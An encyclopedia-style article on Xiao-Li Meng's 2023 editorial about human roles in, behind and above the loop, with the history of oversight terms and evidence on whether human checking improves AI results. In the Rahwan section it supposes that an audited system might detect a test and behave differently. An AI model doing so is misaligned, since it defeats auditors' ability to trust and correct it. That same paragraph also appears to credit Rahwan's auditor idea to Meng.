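# Xiao-Li Meng's 2023 editorial on humans in, behind and above the loop

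## The editorial and what prompted it

*Data Science and Engineering With Human in the Loop*, whose full title goes on to add "Behind the Loop" and "Above the Loop", is an editorial by the statistician Xiao-Li Meng, published in April 2023 in *Harvard Data Science Review*. Meng has been the journal's founding editor-in-chief since 2018. The "loop" is the repeating cycle in which a system takes in information, produces an output or an action, and receives the result. Engineers have written about a human "in the loop" since the 1950s, but "behind the loop" and "above the loop" are not standard terms.

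The editorial's library catalogue record lists MIT Press as the publisher and 1 April 2023 as the date. The day is probably nominal, since another article in the same issue (volume 5, issue 2) is dated 27 April. Meng's editorials usually gather all the articles of an issue under one theme, and this title looks like such a theme. However, the record has no abstract and classes the text only as an article. Any account of what prompted the editorial is therefore an inference from its date and from what Meng and his journal were publishing in the same weeks, much of which was about ChatGPT.

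### Meng and the journal

Meng was born in 1963, studied at Fudan University in Shanghai and took his doctorate at Harvard in 1990 under the statistician Donald Rubin, with a thesis on incomplete data. Much of his research concerns Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods for drawing random samples from probability distributions too complicated to handle directly. He won the COPSS Presidents' Award, one of the main prizes in statistics, in 2001, and chaired Harvard's statistics department from 2004 to 2012. He was also faculty co-director of LabXchange, an online platform for science education, when Chen (2026) interviewed him in *Statistician 2.0* for the American Statistical Association's magazine.

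The journal belongs to the Harvard Data Science Initiative and published its first issue on 2 July 2019. It is free to read, and Meng wants it to reach well beyond specialists. In 2022 it published 92 articles and had about 325,000 users, according to the initiative's *HDSI Annual Report 2022–2023*.

Meng was on sabbatical from July 2021 to December 2022, and the Initiative's two faculty directors, Francesca Dominici and David Parkes, edited the journal in his place. Their term ended with issue 5.1 in January 2023, and the loop editorial appeared in the next issue, after Meng's return. In his letter for the annual report, he wrote that the journal's board normally solicits more than 60% of its submissions, but that this effort had largely stopped in 2022. His plans for the coming year included special issues or themes on climate change, data privacy and generative AI (systems that produce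 text, images or other material on request).

The journal's podcast covered the subject before the editorial, in a conversation with the psychologist Steven Pinker on 20 April 2023 titled *The Intelligence and Rationality of AI and Humans*. The episode notes include the question of whether platforms like ChatGPT will be "running the world anytime soon".

### ChatGPT in early 2023

OpenAI had released ChatGPT a few months earlier, at the end of November 2022, as a free chatbot that replied fluently within seconds to requests typed in ordinary language. It ran on a large language model, a program that learns from an enormous body of text to predict which words come next. The version Meng first tried used GPT-3.5, a model that later systems have far surpassed.

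Chatbots and language models were not new, but who used them had changed. *How Can IJDS Authors, Reviewers, and Editors Use (and Misuse) Generative AI?*, a May 2023 editorial in another data science journal, noted that the public had already taken up these tools for purposes unrelated to research. It also noted that older generative methods, such as simulation software, produce a whole sample of observations, whereas people mostly used ChatGPT to get a single answer to a single question. One answer doesn't show how much the next might differ, and statisticians normally check that variation before they trust a number.

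Institutions were improvising their responses to ChatGPT. Schools rewrote their rules on homework, the *Science* family of journals changed its editorial policies after receiving manuscripts that listed ChatGPT as a co-author, and employers worried about staff pasting confidential data into it. Individuals mostly played with it. Tarran (2023), in *How is ChatGPT changing data science?*, observed that many people first tested it with a question they already knew the answer to.

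### "First Contact"

Meng's own tests were similar. He described them in *ChatGPT: First Contact*, published on 31 March 2023 in XL-Files, his column for the Institute of Mathematical Statistics.

The first concerned fundraising for the journal. On 25 February, he typed a one-line request to ChatGPT for a strategy. It immediately produced eight steps, which included identifying donors, writing a case for support, setting giving levels, holding events and seeking bequests. None of the ideas was new to him, but he was struck that no human strategist could have produced such a list instantly, and that he had given an instruction he would have thought too terse for an employee. He concluded that the technology would replace some human jobs and do them much better, as calculators had replaced the abacus. He left open how far this would go.

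The second test is more informative because Meng had something to check the answer against. He and some colleagues were writing an article of statistical advice for an astrophysics journal. Each of its eight sections was headed by a variation on the statistician George Box's maxim that all models are wrong but some are useful. Meng suspected that the list was too clever, so he took the authors' names off the draft and had PhD students in his course on communicating statistics review it. In four reports, the students recommended rejection and resubmission, mainly because eight maxims were too many to be as forceful as Box's one. Meng was delighted, and asked ChatGPT to condense the eight into four or five.

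It returned four, on data, modeling, methods and results. Meng liked the rhythm of the line on modeling but saw that his point 7, on computation, was missing. That maxim warned that every computation is vulnerable to error but that some are more resilient than others, and he called it critical and often overlooked. Point 6, on how some assumptions are easier to check than others, has no clear counterpart in the four either, though Meng did not remark on it. The shorter list had therefore lost one of the eight points, arguably two. Meng could notice the omission because he had helped to write the original, but someone who had seen only the four would have had no reason to suspect a gap. This was one exchange with one early model, so it doesn't show how often such systems drop things.

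The third episode was an accident. A colleague of Meng's had sent his mother a birthday poem written by ChatGPT, with a subject line saying it came from an "artificial heart". Meng put the story into his column and asked ChatGPT whether his sentence was proper English. It corrected his verb, as he expected, but it also commented, without being asked, that the phrase "artificial heart" was a unique and interesting touch because it suggested that the poem might be heartfelt even though an artificial intelligence had written it.

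Meng wrote that ChatGPT had understood his pun, "for all practical purposes and intentions of the term". The qualification matters because a program that has absorbed a great deal of literary commentary could produce such a remark with or without understanding the pun, and one remark cannot settle whether ChatGPT understood it. But Meng was more interested in his own reaction. The remark had pleased him as a person's praise would, and more purely, since he could see no motive behind it. He allowed for a cynical reading, in which ChatGPT was using him as a guinea pig. Either way, a machine had engaged him emotionally, and he thought that worth discussing.

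Amid the jokes in his column, Meng also expressed worry. He called the time "exciting but dark", because almost everyone, himself included, was "in the deep dark" about the science behind ChatGPT and similar products. He described ChatGPT as an engineering masterstroke, but wrote that without knowing the science, nobody could be sure it would not bring on a massive stroke in society. He thought this unlikely, as a stroke is for any one person, and similarly recommended steady collective mental exercise as prevention. The editorial's title, only weeks later, pairs "Data Science" with "Engineering". This may echo the column's contrast between engineering that works and science that few outsiders can inspect, though this is a guess.

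### The vocabulary Meng was adding to

Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues suggest in *Let Me Take Over* (2021) that the word "loop" may come from control theory, the engineering of systems that regulate themselves. Such a system repeatedly measures its own state and adjusts it towards a target. A thermostat, for example, reads the temperature of a room, compares it with the setting, switches the heating on or off, and reads again.

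If the heating cannot start until someone presses a button, that person is *in the loop*. If the thermostat runs by itself while a caretaker watches the readings and can override it, the caretaker is *on the loop*. If it runs with nobody watching, people are *out of the loop*. The building's owner is *in command* because they decide whether to have a thermostat at all, what it may control and when to turn it off for good.

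People have never used these terms that neatly. Anderson and Fort (2022), in *Human Where?*, searched old technical reports and papers for the terms' origins. The earliest clear use of "human in the loop" they found in print is in a 1958 US Naval Research Laboratory report, though they think engineers were probably saying it in the 1940s. The context was weapons control, where engineers saw the human operator as a problem. Birmingham and Taylor, two engineers of the period, had explained in 1954 that an operator adapts to whatever system he is given. This makes up for poor design, but it also means that no equation for his behaviour with one machine holds for another. They advised designers to ask as little of him as possible, ideally behaviour "no more complex than that of a simple amplifier", and to replace him with a mechanism where they could.

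This is very different from the reassuring sense the phrase has now. The idea of a person watching the machine for safety also appeared early, but as a secondary meaning. By 1988 "human in the loop" could also describe a simulation with live participants, and by 1993 it could mean a person training a machine-learning algorithm, or anyone involved in any way.

The companion terms also have odd histories. Joseph Shea, who managed the Apollo programme, was already calling "man out of the loop" a catchphrase in 1963, and writers have disagreed ever since about whether someone who can still take back control counts as out of the loop. The earliest use of "human on the loop" that Anderson and Fort found, from 2000, concerns touch devices that let people feel the surfaces of virtual museum objects, rather than supervision. The supervisory sense appeared about a decade later, in work on planning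 drone missions.

"Human in command" is the newest term and apparently dates from 2019, when an expert group advising the European Commission published ethics guidelines for AI. The group used three of the terms to describe levels of oversight. A human in the loop can intervene in every decision cycle. A human on the loop can intervene during the system's design and monitors its operation. A human in command oversees the system's whole activity, including its social and legal effects, and can decide "when and how to use the system in any particular situation".

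Anderson and Fort think the ladder places the person outside the machine, steering it, and leaves out the older picture of the person as one of the machine's parts, which they regard as the real ethical difficulty. They doubt that adding new terms will help, and would prefer to rate how far people take part in the communities that make a technology. They made this argument in August 2022, eight months before Meng published an editorial whose title added two more positions, behind and above the loop.

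*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) proposes defining the terms by cause and effect instead of spatial position. A human is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without that person's contribution, and on the loop if the process produces decisions by default but the person can stop or change them. One person can be both. In the paper's example, a self-driving car asks its driver to confirm each lane change, which puts the driver in the loop, but it picks its own route unless the driver objects, which puts the same driver on the loop. These definitions conflict with some common usage. A manager who may overrule an automated hiring recommendation, but whose silence lets it through, is on the loop even if the company says the manager is in it. The expert group's human in the loop would often fail the test too, because that person only has to be able to intervene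 in each cycle.

By the same test, Meng was in the loop when he condensed his maxims, since ChatGPT's text could reach the astrophysics journal only if he passed it on. People were applying the phrase "in the loop" to ChatGPT by then. *ChatGPT: More than a "Weapon of Mass Deception"*, a paper from the same month as the editorial, proposed keeping humans in the loop to limit misuse of the chatbot.

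Everyday definitions of "human in the loop" remain broad. Stanford HAI's *What is Human-in-the-Loop?* covers any AI system that operates with human feedback or intervention. IT Brew's *What makes a good human in the loop?* (2026) quotes a definition from *Harvard Data Science Review*, which describes a need for people to interact, intervene and use their judgment "to control or change the outcome". Ferreyra and Hatcher-Mbu (2026), in *Beyond the Algorithm*, use a longer version of the same wording that mentions generative AI, which suggests the definition is recent. Neither of the 2026 pieces identifies the article it came from, and Meng's editorial is only a plausible candidate.

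His other two prepositions, "behind" and "above", are harder to match to established terms. As Anderson and Fort point out, some publications write "human over the loop" where most write "on the loop". One is a 2020 governance framework from Singapore's data protection commission. A reader new to "above the loop" could take it to mean that kind of supervisor or, just as easily, the expert group's "human in command".

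## What Meng means by in, behind and above the loop

The most likely reading of Meng's title is that people in the loop take part in a system's work as it runs, people behind the loop built the system or supplied its data, and people above the loop decide whether to use it and for what. This is an interpretation, because the catalogue record of the editorial contains no definitions and neither Meng's *First Contact* column nor its sequel uses the terms. These sources also don't show which examples he chose for each role or whether he ranked the roles.

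### Reading the three prepositions

The standard sense of "in the loop" covers several jobs. In *Humans in the Loop*, a law review article from the month before the editorial, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) set out the many roles that regulators might expect the person in the loop to play. They urged regulators to choose among these roles instead of "carelessly placing a human in the loop".

"Behind the loop" is harder to interpret. In ordinary English, the people behind a product are those who made it, so the phrase could mean designers, programmers and testers. It could also mean people whose work the public never sees, such as those who label training data, or people who have fallen behind a system and can no longer follow what it does. Meng is fond of puns and may have meant more than one of these.

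Meng's later column *Xiao-Li Meng chats some more about ChatGPT*, the sequel to his March column, gives some support to a reading that includes the people who supply data. In it, Meng described ChatGPT as giving individuals access to a digitized form of humanity's collective knowledge, however incomplete or biased. On that view, everyone whose writing went into the training data is behind the system.

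The same column shows how such a person can also be part of a loop. Meng had asked ChatGPT for representative articles he had written. In March, all four articles that GPT-3.5 listed were fictional. On 20 August, it listed five, of which four were real. The newer GPT-4 listed six but gave the wrong authors for four. Meng could spot these errors easily because the publications were his own. He warned that unchecked fictions can end up in the training data of later systems. A researcher who copies a false reference into an article would then help shape the next model without having worked on it.

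"Above the loop" could match either "human in command" or "human on the loop". These differ because a supervisor may be able to stop a bad output without having a say in whether the system should exist. The sequel slightly supports "in command". Meng thought that bans on technology rarely work and recommended studying its benefits and dangers, then "steering it in the right direction". Steering is a job for people who set directions, but he wasn't defining "above the loop" there.

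The title joins the roles with "and" and doesn't imply that they are exclusive. A statistician could hold all three by writing a forecasting program, approving each forecast before it goes out, and choosing which decisions the forecasts may inform. "Above" hints at a higher rank, but a programmer's choice of data may affect the results more than anything a board of directors does later, so the word is poor evidence that Meng put one role over the others.

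### Where the loop ends

Much of the difference between Meng's vocabulary and other people's comes from how large they take the loop to be. Methnani and colleagues note that in systems made up of both people and machines, the loop widens to cover the whole life cycle, from development to deployment and beyond. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) similarly extends it to requirements, design, development, use, operations and governance. If the loop is that large, designers and regulators are already in it, which leaves hardly anyone behind or above it.

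*Humans Outside the Loop* (2023) defines the loop more narrowly. It concerns the control people exert through data selection, design, training, testing and tuning, and it places those people outside the loop. The programmer who picks the training data is "in", "outside" or "behind" the loop depending on the author. The difference is only in wording, because the programmer does the same work and has the same power in each case.

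Other differences are substantive and concern when a person acts, what that person can change, and whether the system can proceed without them. Baum and Laux define their terms by the last of these, comparing the human in the loop to a gate and the human on the loop to a switch. They also allow the person on the loop to intervene in the AI, the people working with it, their tools, the surrounding organization, or the output before it takes effect. A hospital director who can suspend a diagnostic system would therefore count as on the loop, even if a reader of Meng's title would put the director above it.

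However, their classification covers only involvement while a system is running. An engineer who designed the system and then left the company is neither in nor on the loop by their test, although the engineer's choices still affect every output. This is the best argument for a separate term such as "behind the loop".

Software agents are now a clear example. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) describes "loop engineering", in which a programmer writes a specification for the cycle an AI agent will repeat, instead of prompting it step by step. Because the programmer does this before the agent starts, they are behind the loop on the reading given here. The same programmer may also be in the loop. Of the loops in the public collection the paper examined, 36% required human approval, mostly for destructive, financial or external actions, or actions in live systems.

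The prepositions are less useful for telling how much control anyone has. *Humanwashing* (2026) separates a control loop from an information loop. In an engineer's control loop, a signal travels from a sensor to a controller to a device that acts, and the result returns to the sensor. A person on that path can alter what happens. A person in an information loop is only told what happens, which is all someone wants when they ask a colleague to "keep me in the loop." An executive who receives a dashboard of an AI system's results but can't change them is only in an information loop, and calling them "above the loop" would suggest an authority they don't have.

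The Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"* (2021) makes the related complaint that policymakers adopted "on the loop" and "nearby the loop" to put people further from systems. The complaint could extend to "behind" and "above", which also describe people at some distance from each decision. It would be weaker if Meng meant these people to work alongside someone in the loop rather than replace that person, as his "and" suggests.

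All of these terms also treat the machine's process as the main one and place people around it. In *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024) think that in many systems a person is in control and the AI assists, so "AI in the loop" would be a better name. Meng's session with his eight maxims fits this description, since he decided what to ask, what to keep and when to stop. If the AI is an assistant, a test should measure how well the person does with its help, but Natarajan and colleagues find that existing evaluations often overemphasize the performance of the AI component.

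### Society in the loop

The earlier proposal closest to "above the loop" is "society in the loop", from the computer scientist Iyad Rahwan's *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017). Rahwan gives the ordinary human in the loop two functions. One is to notice and correct the system's mistakes, as when a credit scoring program rejects an adult because of a typing error in the applicant's age. The other is to be someone who can be held accountable. Rahwan says this person may work in a tight control loop, like a drone operator, or in a much slower one, like the programmers of a self-driving car over several years of development. The slower loop includes many of the people one would naturally describe as "behind" the loop.

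Rahwan thinks keeping a human in the loop works when everyone agrees on the goal. A pilot overseeing an autopilot doesn't need to ask the passengers whether to land safely. But a system that controls millions of self-driving cars may have to trade the safety of passengers against that of pedestrians, and no operator has the authority to make that choice for everyone. Rahwan therefore says society must also agree on how to balance the values a system could serve, and on who receives the benefits and who bears the burdens. He writes this as "SITL = HITL + Social Contract", where SITL means society in the loop and HITL means human in the loop.

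He uses speed limits as a comparison. A limit of zero would prevent every crash, but nobody could drive anywhere, so regulators look for a balance that the public will accept and adjust it as they learn. To do the same for an algorithm, people need ways to express what they expect of it, and someone has to measure whether it complies. Rahwan and his colleagues had collected over 30 million decisions from a public survey on how self-driving cars should act in moral dilemmas. He also discusses a proposal to program cars with the choice people would make if they didn't know whether they would be the passenger or the pedestrian. That choice is to make the worst possible outcome as mild as possible.

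To check compliance, Meng suggests using auditors who would, for example, send sample applications to a hiring algorithm to look for discrimination. The audits would have to continue after approval, because a system might detect a test and behave differently, as some cars did in emissions tests.

Rahwan considers the objection that the public cannot know enough about every technical question. He cites the journalist Walter Lippmann, who thought that public opinion should only check the use of power, with the help of experts who disagree. Rahwan replies that the public also shapes the values by which people judge the experts, and that experts alone cannot dictate those values.

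Society in the loop and human in command both concern a system's purposes and wider effects, and "above the loop" may too. They differ in who decides. A company's directors can be in command of a system without asking anyone it affects, and on the likeliest reading they would also be above the loop. Rahwan requires the affected public to have a say. His word "in" also matters, because the public's reaction has to return to the system and change it. A ministry that published principles for AI but never checked whether anyone followed them might be above the loop in some sense, but it would not have put society in the loop.

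### An application: acne prescriptions by AI

A hypothetical case, not taken from Meng, shows how well these terms describe an arrangement that changes over time. In it, a state lets a company run a pilot in which an AI issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions for the next 400 after they are made, and then checks a weekly sample.

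The table applies the standard terms and the likeliest reading of Meng's.

| Who | What they do | Standard term | Reading of Meng's terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician, first 100 patients | Approves every prescription | In the loop | In |
| Physician, up to the 500th patient | Reviews decisions afterwards | On the loop for the pilot, if the physician can change it | Unclear |
| Physician, later patients | Checks a weekly sample | The same, with less information | Unclear |
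| Company | Supplies the AI | In command, in part | Behind, and partly above |
| State | Permits the pilot | In command | Above |

The first stage is easy to classify because no prescription reaches a patient until the physician approves it. After the 100th patient, the classification depends on what counts as the output. If it is the prescription, the physician acts too late to be on the loop, because Baum and Laux require an intervention that can prevent, modify or override the decision or the process itself. If it is the whole course of treatment, the physician may still be able to intervene, for example by telling the patient to stop using a cream. If it is the pilot, a physician who only files a report is in an information loop, and would need the power to have the AI corrected or suspended to be on the loop.

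When a physician reviews only a weekly sample of prescriptions, no physician is in or on the loop for a patient outside the sample. The physician can still monitor the overall error rate, but how well depends on the sample size. Suppose, for illustration, that one prescription in 100 is wrong and that the physician recognizes every error. A random sample of 50 would then contain at least one error with a probability of 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%, so a physician who checked all 50 carefully would more often than not find nothing wrong.

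The company is behind the loop because it supplies the AI, but it is also partly in command if it decides when to offer or withdraw the service. If its engineers adjust the AI in response to the physician's reviews, they are in a slower loop of the kind Rahwan described. The state is above the loop because it decides whether the pilot can run. State approval alone doesn't put society in the loop, though. That depends on whether the public had a say in the trade-off between easier access to treatment and the risk of a mistake, and on whether the results can change the rules.

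Patients are hard to classify under any of the schemes. If an AI can't prescribe without a patient's request and answers, the patient is in the loop by Baum and Laux's test. Yet few people would call this oversight, since someone can make a necessary contribution to a decision without being able to judge it.

Nearly all the practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) agreed that a human in the loop is the current default, and many expected the same shift from approval to monitoring in their own fields. One interviewee, speaking about the energy industry, hoped to "incrementally release the human" as confidence in a system grew. In the acne case, the thresholds of 100 and 500 patients would set the pace of that release in advance. The same study includes a defence case in which national law requires human responsibility for lethal decisions, however capable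 the technology becomes. The people who made that law could be described as above the loop, and they have decided to keep a human in it.

### Citations and reception

The editorial seems to have had little direct influence on how others classify human roles. The only clear citation is in *What is Human-in-the-Loop, Really?*, a slide presentation that the systems engineers Aditya Singh and Zoe Szajnfarber gave at a conference in Washington in September 2023 and that appeared online in June 2025. The definition that IT Brew quoted from Meng's journal may also reflect the editorial's influence. Other uses of "above the loop" are not by themselves evidence of that influence, because the phrase is an easy variation on the existing "over the loop".

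Singh and Szajnfarber were trying to clarify a term that people apply to self-driving cars, missile defence and email filters. They cite Meng on a slide that separates "in" from "on" by whether the task needs the person, much as the definitions of Baum and Laux do. Their example is the Patriot missile system, which has a mode for each. In semi-automatic mode it does not fire until an operator authorizes it, and in automatic mode it fires unless the operator overrides it.

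The slides don't cover "behind" or "above". On the slide that cites Meng, Singh and Szajnfarber write that the literature has yet to "meaningfully distinguish architecture beyond in and on the loop", which is surprising because Meng's title names three positions. They may have been classifying how people and machines share a task during operation, and taken Meng's other two roles to lie outside that. This would fit the reading of "behind" and "above" as the people who make and govern a system, but it is weak evidence, since the slides don't discuss his terms.

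They did add a position of their own, "AI under the loop", for systems in which the AI does the supervising that people usually do. Automatic emergency braking seems to fit, since the driver controls the car and the system brakes only when it detects an imminent crash.

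## Who is responsible, and whether human oversight works

Anyone arguing for keeping people in, behind and above the loop has to show that their presence improves the results and that at least one of them can fairly be held responsible for a failure.

### The argument as premises

The argument below is a reconstruction of Meng's. The conclusion comes from the editorial's title, and the first two premises come from things he wrote or said later, so the editorial may make the argument differently.

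1. AI systems make mistakes that look credible, and wider use will bring more of them.
2. Some mistakes will happen too fast, and on too large a scale, for anyone to reverse them.
3. People who check an AI system make its results better.
4. Whenever an AI system does serious harm, somebody in, behind or above the loop had enough knowledge and control to bear responsibility fairly.
5. Therefore, people should fill all three positions and answer for what they do in them.

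Meng states the first premise in his August 2023 column and the second in his interview with Chen. In both, he recommends more checking and assumes that it helps, but he doesn't discuss who should take the blame when it fails. His conclusion depends on checking being effective and on someone having enough knowledge and control to be responsible. If checking didn't help, fast and credible mistakes would be a reason to build better software or avoid AI, but not to add people. If nobody had enough knowledge and control, an organization could fill all three positions and still have a *responsibility gap*, which is harm caused by an automated system that nobody can fairly be held responsible for.

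### Meng's position after April 2023

When Meng tested GPT-3.5 on his own publications in August 2023, it gave one false reference, a 1990 article on choosing between statistical models. His supposed co-author was Alan Gelfand, a statistician he has never written with, and the page numbers ran across two unrelated articles in a real journal. The errors he described from GPT-4 were harder to catch because it had put the wrong authors on real titles, so someone who searched for a title would have found it and might have looked no further. In one case, GPT-4 replaced a former student of Meng's with Meng's doctoral adviser.

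Meng thought a model trained on what exists has trouble learning what is absent. None of his titles had ever contained the word "software", yet GPT-4 credited him with an article comparing software packages and also got its year, volume and page numbers wrong. His own correction contains an error too, since he dated the real article to 2012 but placed it in volume 55 of *The American Statistician*, which came out in 2001.

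The exercise covered one author and 15 references, including the four from March, and the models are long out of date, so it doesn't give a general error rate. But it explains why Meng ended by asking readers to scrutinize information more. He didn't think people were better judges of everything, and in the same column he called it a safe bet that generative AI would replace many of the people who classify the sentiment of text, such as whether a news headline is positive or negative.

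Meng's journal then devoted a special issue to generative AI, which included Leslie and Meng's *Future Shock* (2024). The fullest account of his later views is his interview with Chen, published in March 2026 after first appearing in a newsletter in summer 2025. In it, he says that black boxes are not a problem in themselves. Most drivers don't know how an engine works, but they know enough not to use it recklessly. People also learn from misusing an appliance, because the damage is usually small, but with powerful AI, he says, "we often don't get a second chance."

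Meng proposes borrowing the safety culture of chemistry and biology laboratories, where people follow protocols that seem excessive most of the time to prevent rare disasters. He wants statisticians to act as quality control experts from the start of a project, as he once did for the US Census Bureau, where economists built the models and he judged whether their work was legitimate. He also wants developers to build "counter-tools" alongside AI systems to detect, audit and interpret what the systems do, which he compares to countries developing missiles and missile defences together.

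In 2023 Meng's safeguard was a reader in the loop who checks each output, but by 2025 it was mostly design and auditing, which puts more of the work behind the loop. This change fits his worry about speed, since a reader who finds an irreversible mistake is too late to prevent it. He was also talking to a fellow statistician about what statisticians should do next, so it isn't surprising that he gave them a large role.

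Counter-tools that are themselves AI systems may share the blind spots of the models they audit. Taback (2026), in *Generative AI Spotlights the Human Core of Data Science*, observes that different language models tend to choose similar code and strategies for the same task, and conjectures that this is partly because developers train them in similar ways.

### Whether checking improves the results

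Technology leaders often respond to fears about AI by promising that there will always be humans in the loop (Axios, *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now*, 2025). The largest test of whether this helps is now fairly old. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and the AI did separately and together.

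The researchers expressed each difference as Hedges' *g*, which is the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. A *g* of 0.5 means one group did better by half a standard deviation.

| People and AI together, compared with | *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Whichever did better alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, in tasks of choosing between options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
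| The same, in tasks of creating content | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The AI, where the AI did better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The people, where people did better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |

Doctors who get help from an AI will probably do better than they did before, but a hospital whose AI is already more accurate than its doctors may lose accuracy by letting a doctor overrule it.

One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI's advice 69%. In classifying images of birds, the AI alone was also right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time, and people with its advice 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves over the AI.

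Some simple algebra shows what a human checker has to achieve. Suppose the AI is right with probability *a*. The person corrects a share *c* of its wrong answers and spoils a share *s* of its right ones. The final accuracy is

*a* + (1 − *a*)*c* − *as*

and the person helps only if *c*/*s* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*). At 73% accuracy, the person must be 2.7 times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one just to break even. At 99%, the figure is 99 times. A checker who is useful today can therefore become a liability as the AI improves, without getting any worse at the job.

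There are good reasons not to conclude that people should leave the loop. The experiments mostly measured average performance, and a person who makes a few routine answers worse may still be worth keeping if they also prevent a rare disaster. The results also varied widely. Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that 97.7% of the variation between comparisons with the better performer reflects real differences rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to any particular arrangement. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice. Only three experiments assigned people and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their average effect was positive (*g* = 0.22) but far too uncertain to rely on.

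Deciding how to divide the work is a job for people behind the loop, and some evidence suggests that moving expertise there can help. Saghafian and Idan (2024), in *Effective Generative AI*, describe a model that Saghafian's laboratory developed with the Mayo Clinic to reduce readmissions among transplant patients. The experts did much worse than an algorithm that used no human intuition. When the researchers fed the experts' intuition into the algorithm, the combination beat both, although the pattern in the table would have predicted that adding the experts would hurt performance.

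A likely explanation is that the model limited the weight given to the experts' intuition, whereas a person with the final say decides how far to trust their own. This is one result from a laboratory that builds such models, but it suggests that putting experts behind the loop can address the objection about accuracy. That role doesn't provide oversight of individual cases, though, because an expert whose judgment went into the model may never see a particular patient's prediction and so can't stop a bad one.

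People above the loop could also respond by removing the human checker. KMWorld's *Humans in Loops Flows and Dialogues* recommends keeping humans out where they lower accuracy. It suggests that if an AI could land a plane using more variables than the pilots can handle, the safest course might even be to turn off the pilots' controls. But whoever makes that choice needs to know how the AI and the people compare in real use, where the right answer may not be known until much later, if ever.

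### What people do when they are in the loop

The meta-analysis treats people with the same access to an AI as doing roughly the same thing. *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?* (Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues, 2026), a later field experiment, examined how people used the AI. The researchers gave 244 consultants GPT-4, by then an old model, and asked them to recommend a brand and write a memo to persuade the chief executive. The researchers analyzed nearly 5,000 exchanges with the model and found three ways of working.

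About 60% were "cyborgs", who used the AI at every stage, questioned its answers and asked for revisions. Another 14% were "centaurs", who used it for selected tasks and kept control of the overall analysis. The remaining 27% were "self-automators", who handed over whole stages of the work and accepted the output with few or no changes. (The figures add up to 101% because of rounding.)

Centaurs were the most likely to recommend the right brand. Cyborgs and centaurs both wrote more persuasive memos than self-automators. Cyborgs put in a lot of effort, but when they asked the AI to check its own work, its confident justification sometimes convinced them of a wrong answer.

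The article gives rankings without effect sizes, and only about 34 of the consultants were centaurs. The consultants also chose their own ways of working, so the centaurs may have been more accurate because they were already better consultants. Still, the experiment shows that having a human "in the loop" does not guarantee careful checking. All 244 consultants were in the loop, but over a quarter did hardly any checking, although they knew that someone would evaluate their performance.

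People behind or above the loop can try to fix this. A manager can demand more careful work but may struggle to tell who is doing it. Candelon and colleagues note that a self-automator who accepts a draft at once and a cyborg who accepts one after a long argument can look identical in a company's records. Designers can change the interface. An MIT Sloan article on the same research suggests showing how uncertain the AI is, or making people answer a question before they start. The meta-analysis gives some reason to doubt the first idea, since showing people the AI's confidence made no significant difference to combined performance in those earlier experiments.

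Candelon and colleagues report that self-automators gained neither knowledge of the subject nor skill with AI. Taback illustrates why this matters with a calculator that gives 29 as the answer to 12 × 17, which is obviously wrong only to someone who knows arithmetic. An organization that lets its junior staff skip the work may later have nobody able to check that work, whether in, behind or above the loop.

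### The MABA-MABA trap

Adding a person to make up for a machine's shortcomings is an old idea. Engineers used to list what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at", and Crootof and colleagues named the MABA-MABA trap after the initials of those phrases. Policymakers fall into the trap when they add a human to do what an algorithm can't, without considering how the two will work together.

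Suppose a benefits office uses an algorithm because it applies rules consistently, and adds an official because people are better at recognizing unusual cases. But the official may see each case only after the algorithm has scored it, have two minutes to read it, and face questions from a supervisor about every disagreement. The official will then miss most of the unusual cases and may make decisions less consistent by overruling some ordinary ones. Crootof and colleagues therefore want the law to regulate the combined system, drawing on what engineers know about how people work with machines.

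This objection is strong when people are added to correct an algorithm's errors, but weaker when they are there for another reason. For example, an applicant may want a human to hear their case even if that doesn't make the decision more accurate.

Pointing to roles above the loop doesn't answer the objection, because lawmakers and managers are the ones who fall into the trap. People behind the loop can do more, such as giving the official enough time, showing the official the case before the score, and testing the official and the algorithm together before anyone relies on them. But they have little incentive to do so if the law requires only that a human be present.

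### Who can answer for the outcome

Taback argues that humans will remain accountable however capable AI becomes, because the need to take responsibility for the consequences of an analysis doesn't come from the limits of the tools. This is a reason why somebody *should* be responsible, but whether that person had enough knowledge and control to be held responsible fairly depends on the details of the arrangement.

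Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, describe those details with the theory of computation. They model an AI system as an oracle machine, a program that can pause, put a question to an outside source, and continue with the answer. Here the source is a person. A question counts as a "real query" only if different answers can lead to different outputs. The power to stop the machine doesn't count. This gives three types of arrangement:

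- In *trivial monitoring*, the program makes no real queries, and the person can only stop it or let it finish.
- In *endpoint action*, it makes exactly one real query, at the end, and the person's answer is the output.
- In *involved interaction*, it makes more than one, with no limit fixed in advance.

The example is a route planner. A driver who can only take or ignore the suggested route is monitoring trivially. One who picks from a list of routes is involved at the endpoint. If the driver says "I want to visit my sibling" and the planner asks a series of questions, the driver is involved throughout, and the planner may suggest taking the train or going another day.

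A physician who can only approve or refuse an AI's prescription is in the loop by Baum and Laux's test, because nothing happens without approval, but is a trivial monitor under this stricter classification. The physician can't improve the prescription but might prevent a poisoning, so the word "trivial" is misleading. Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge that stopping a process can be a crucial safety role.

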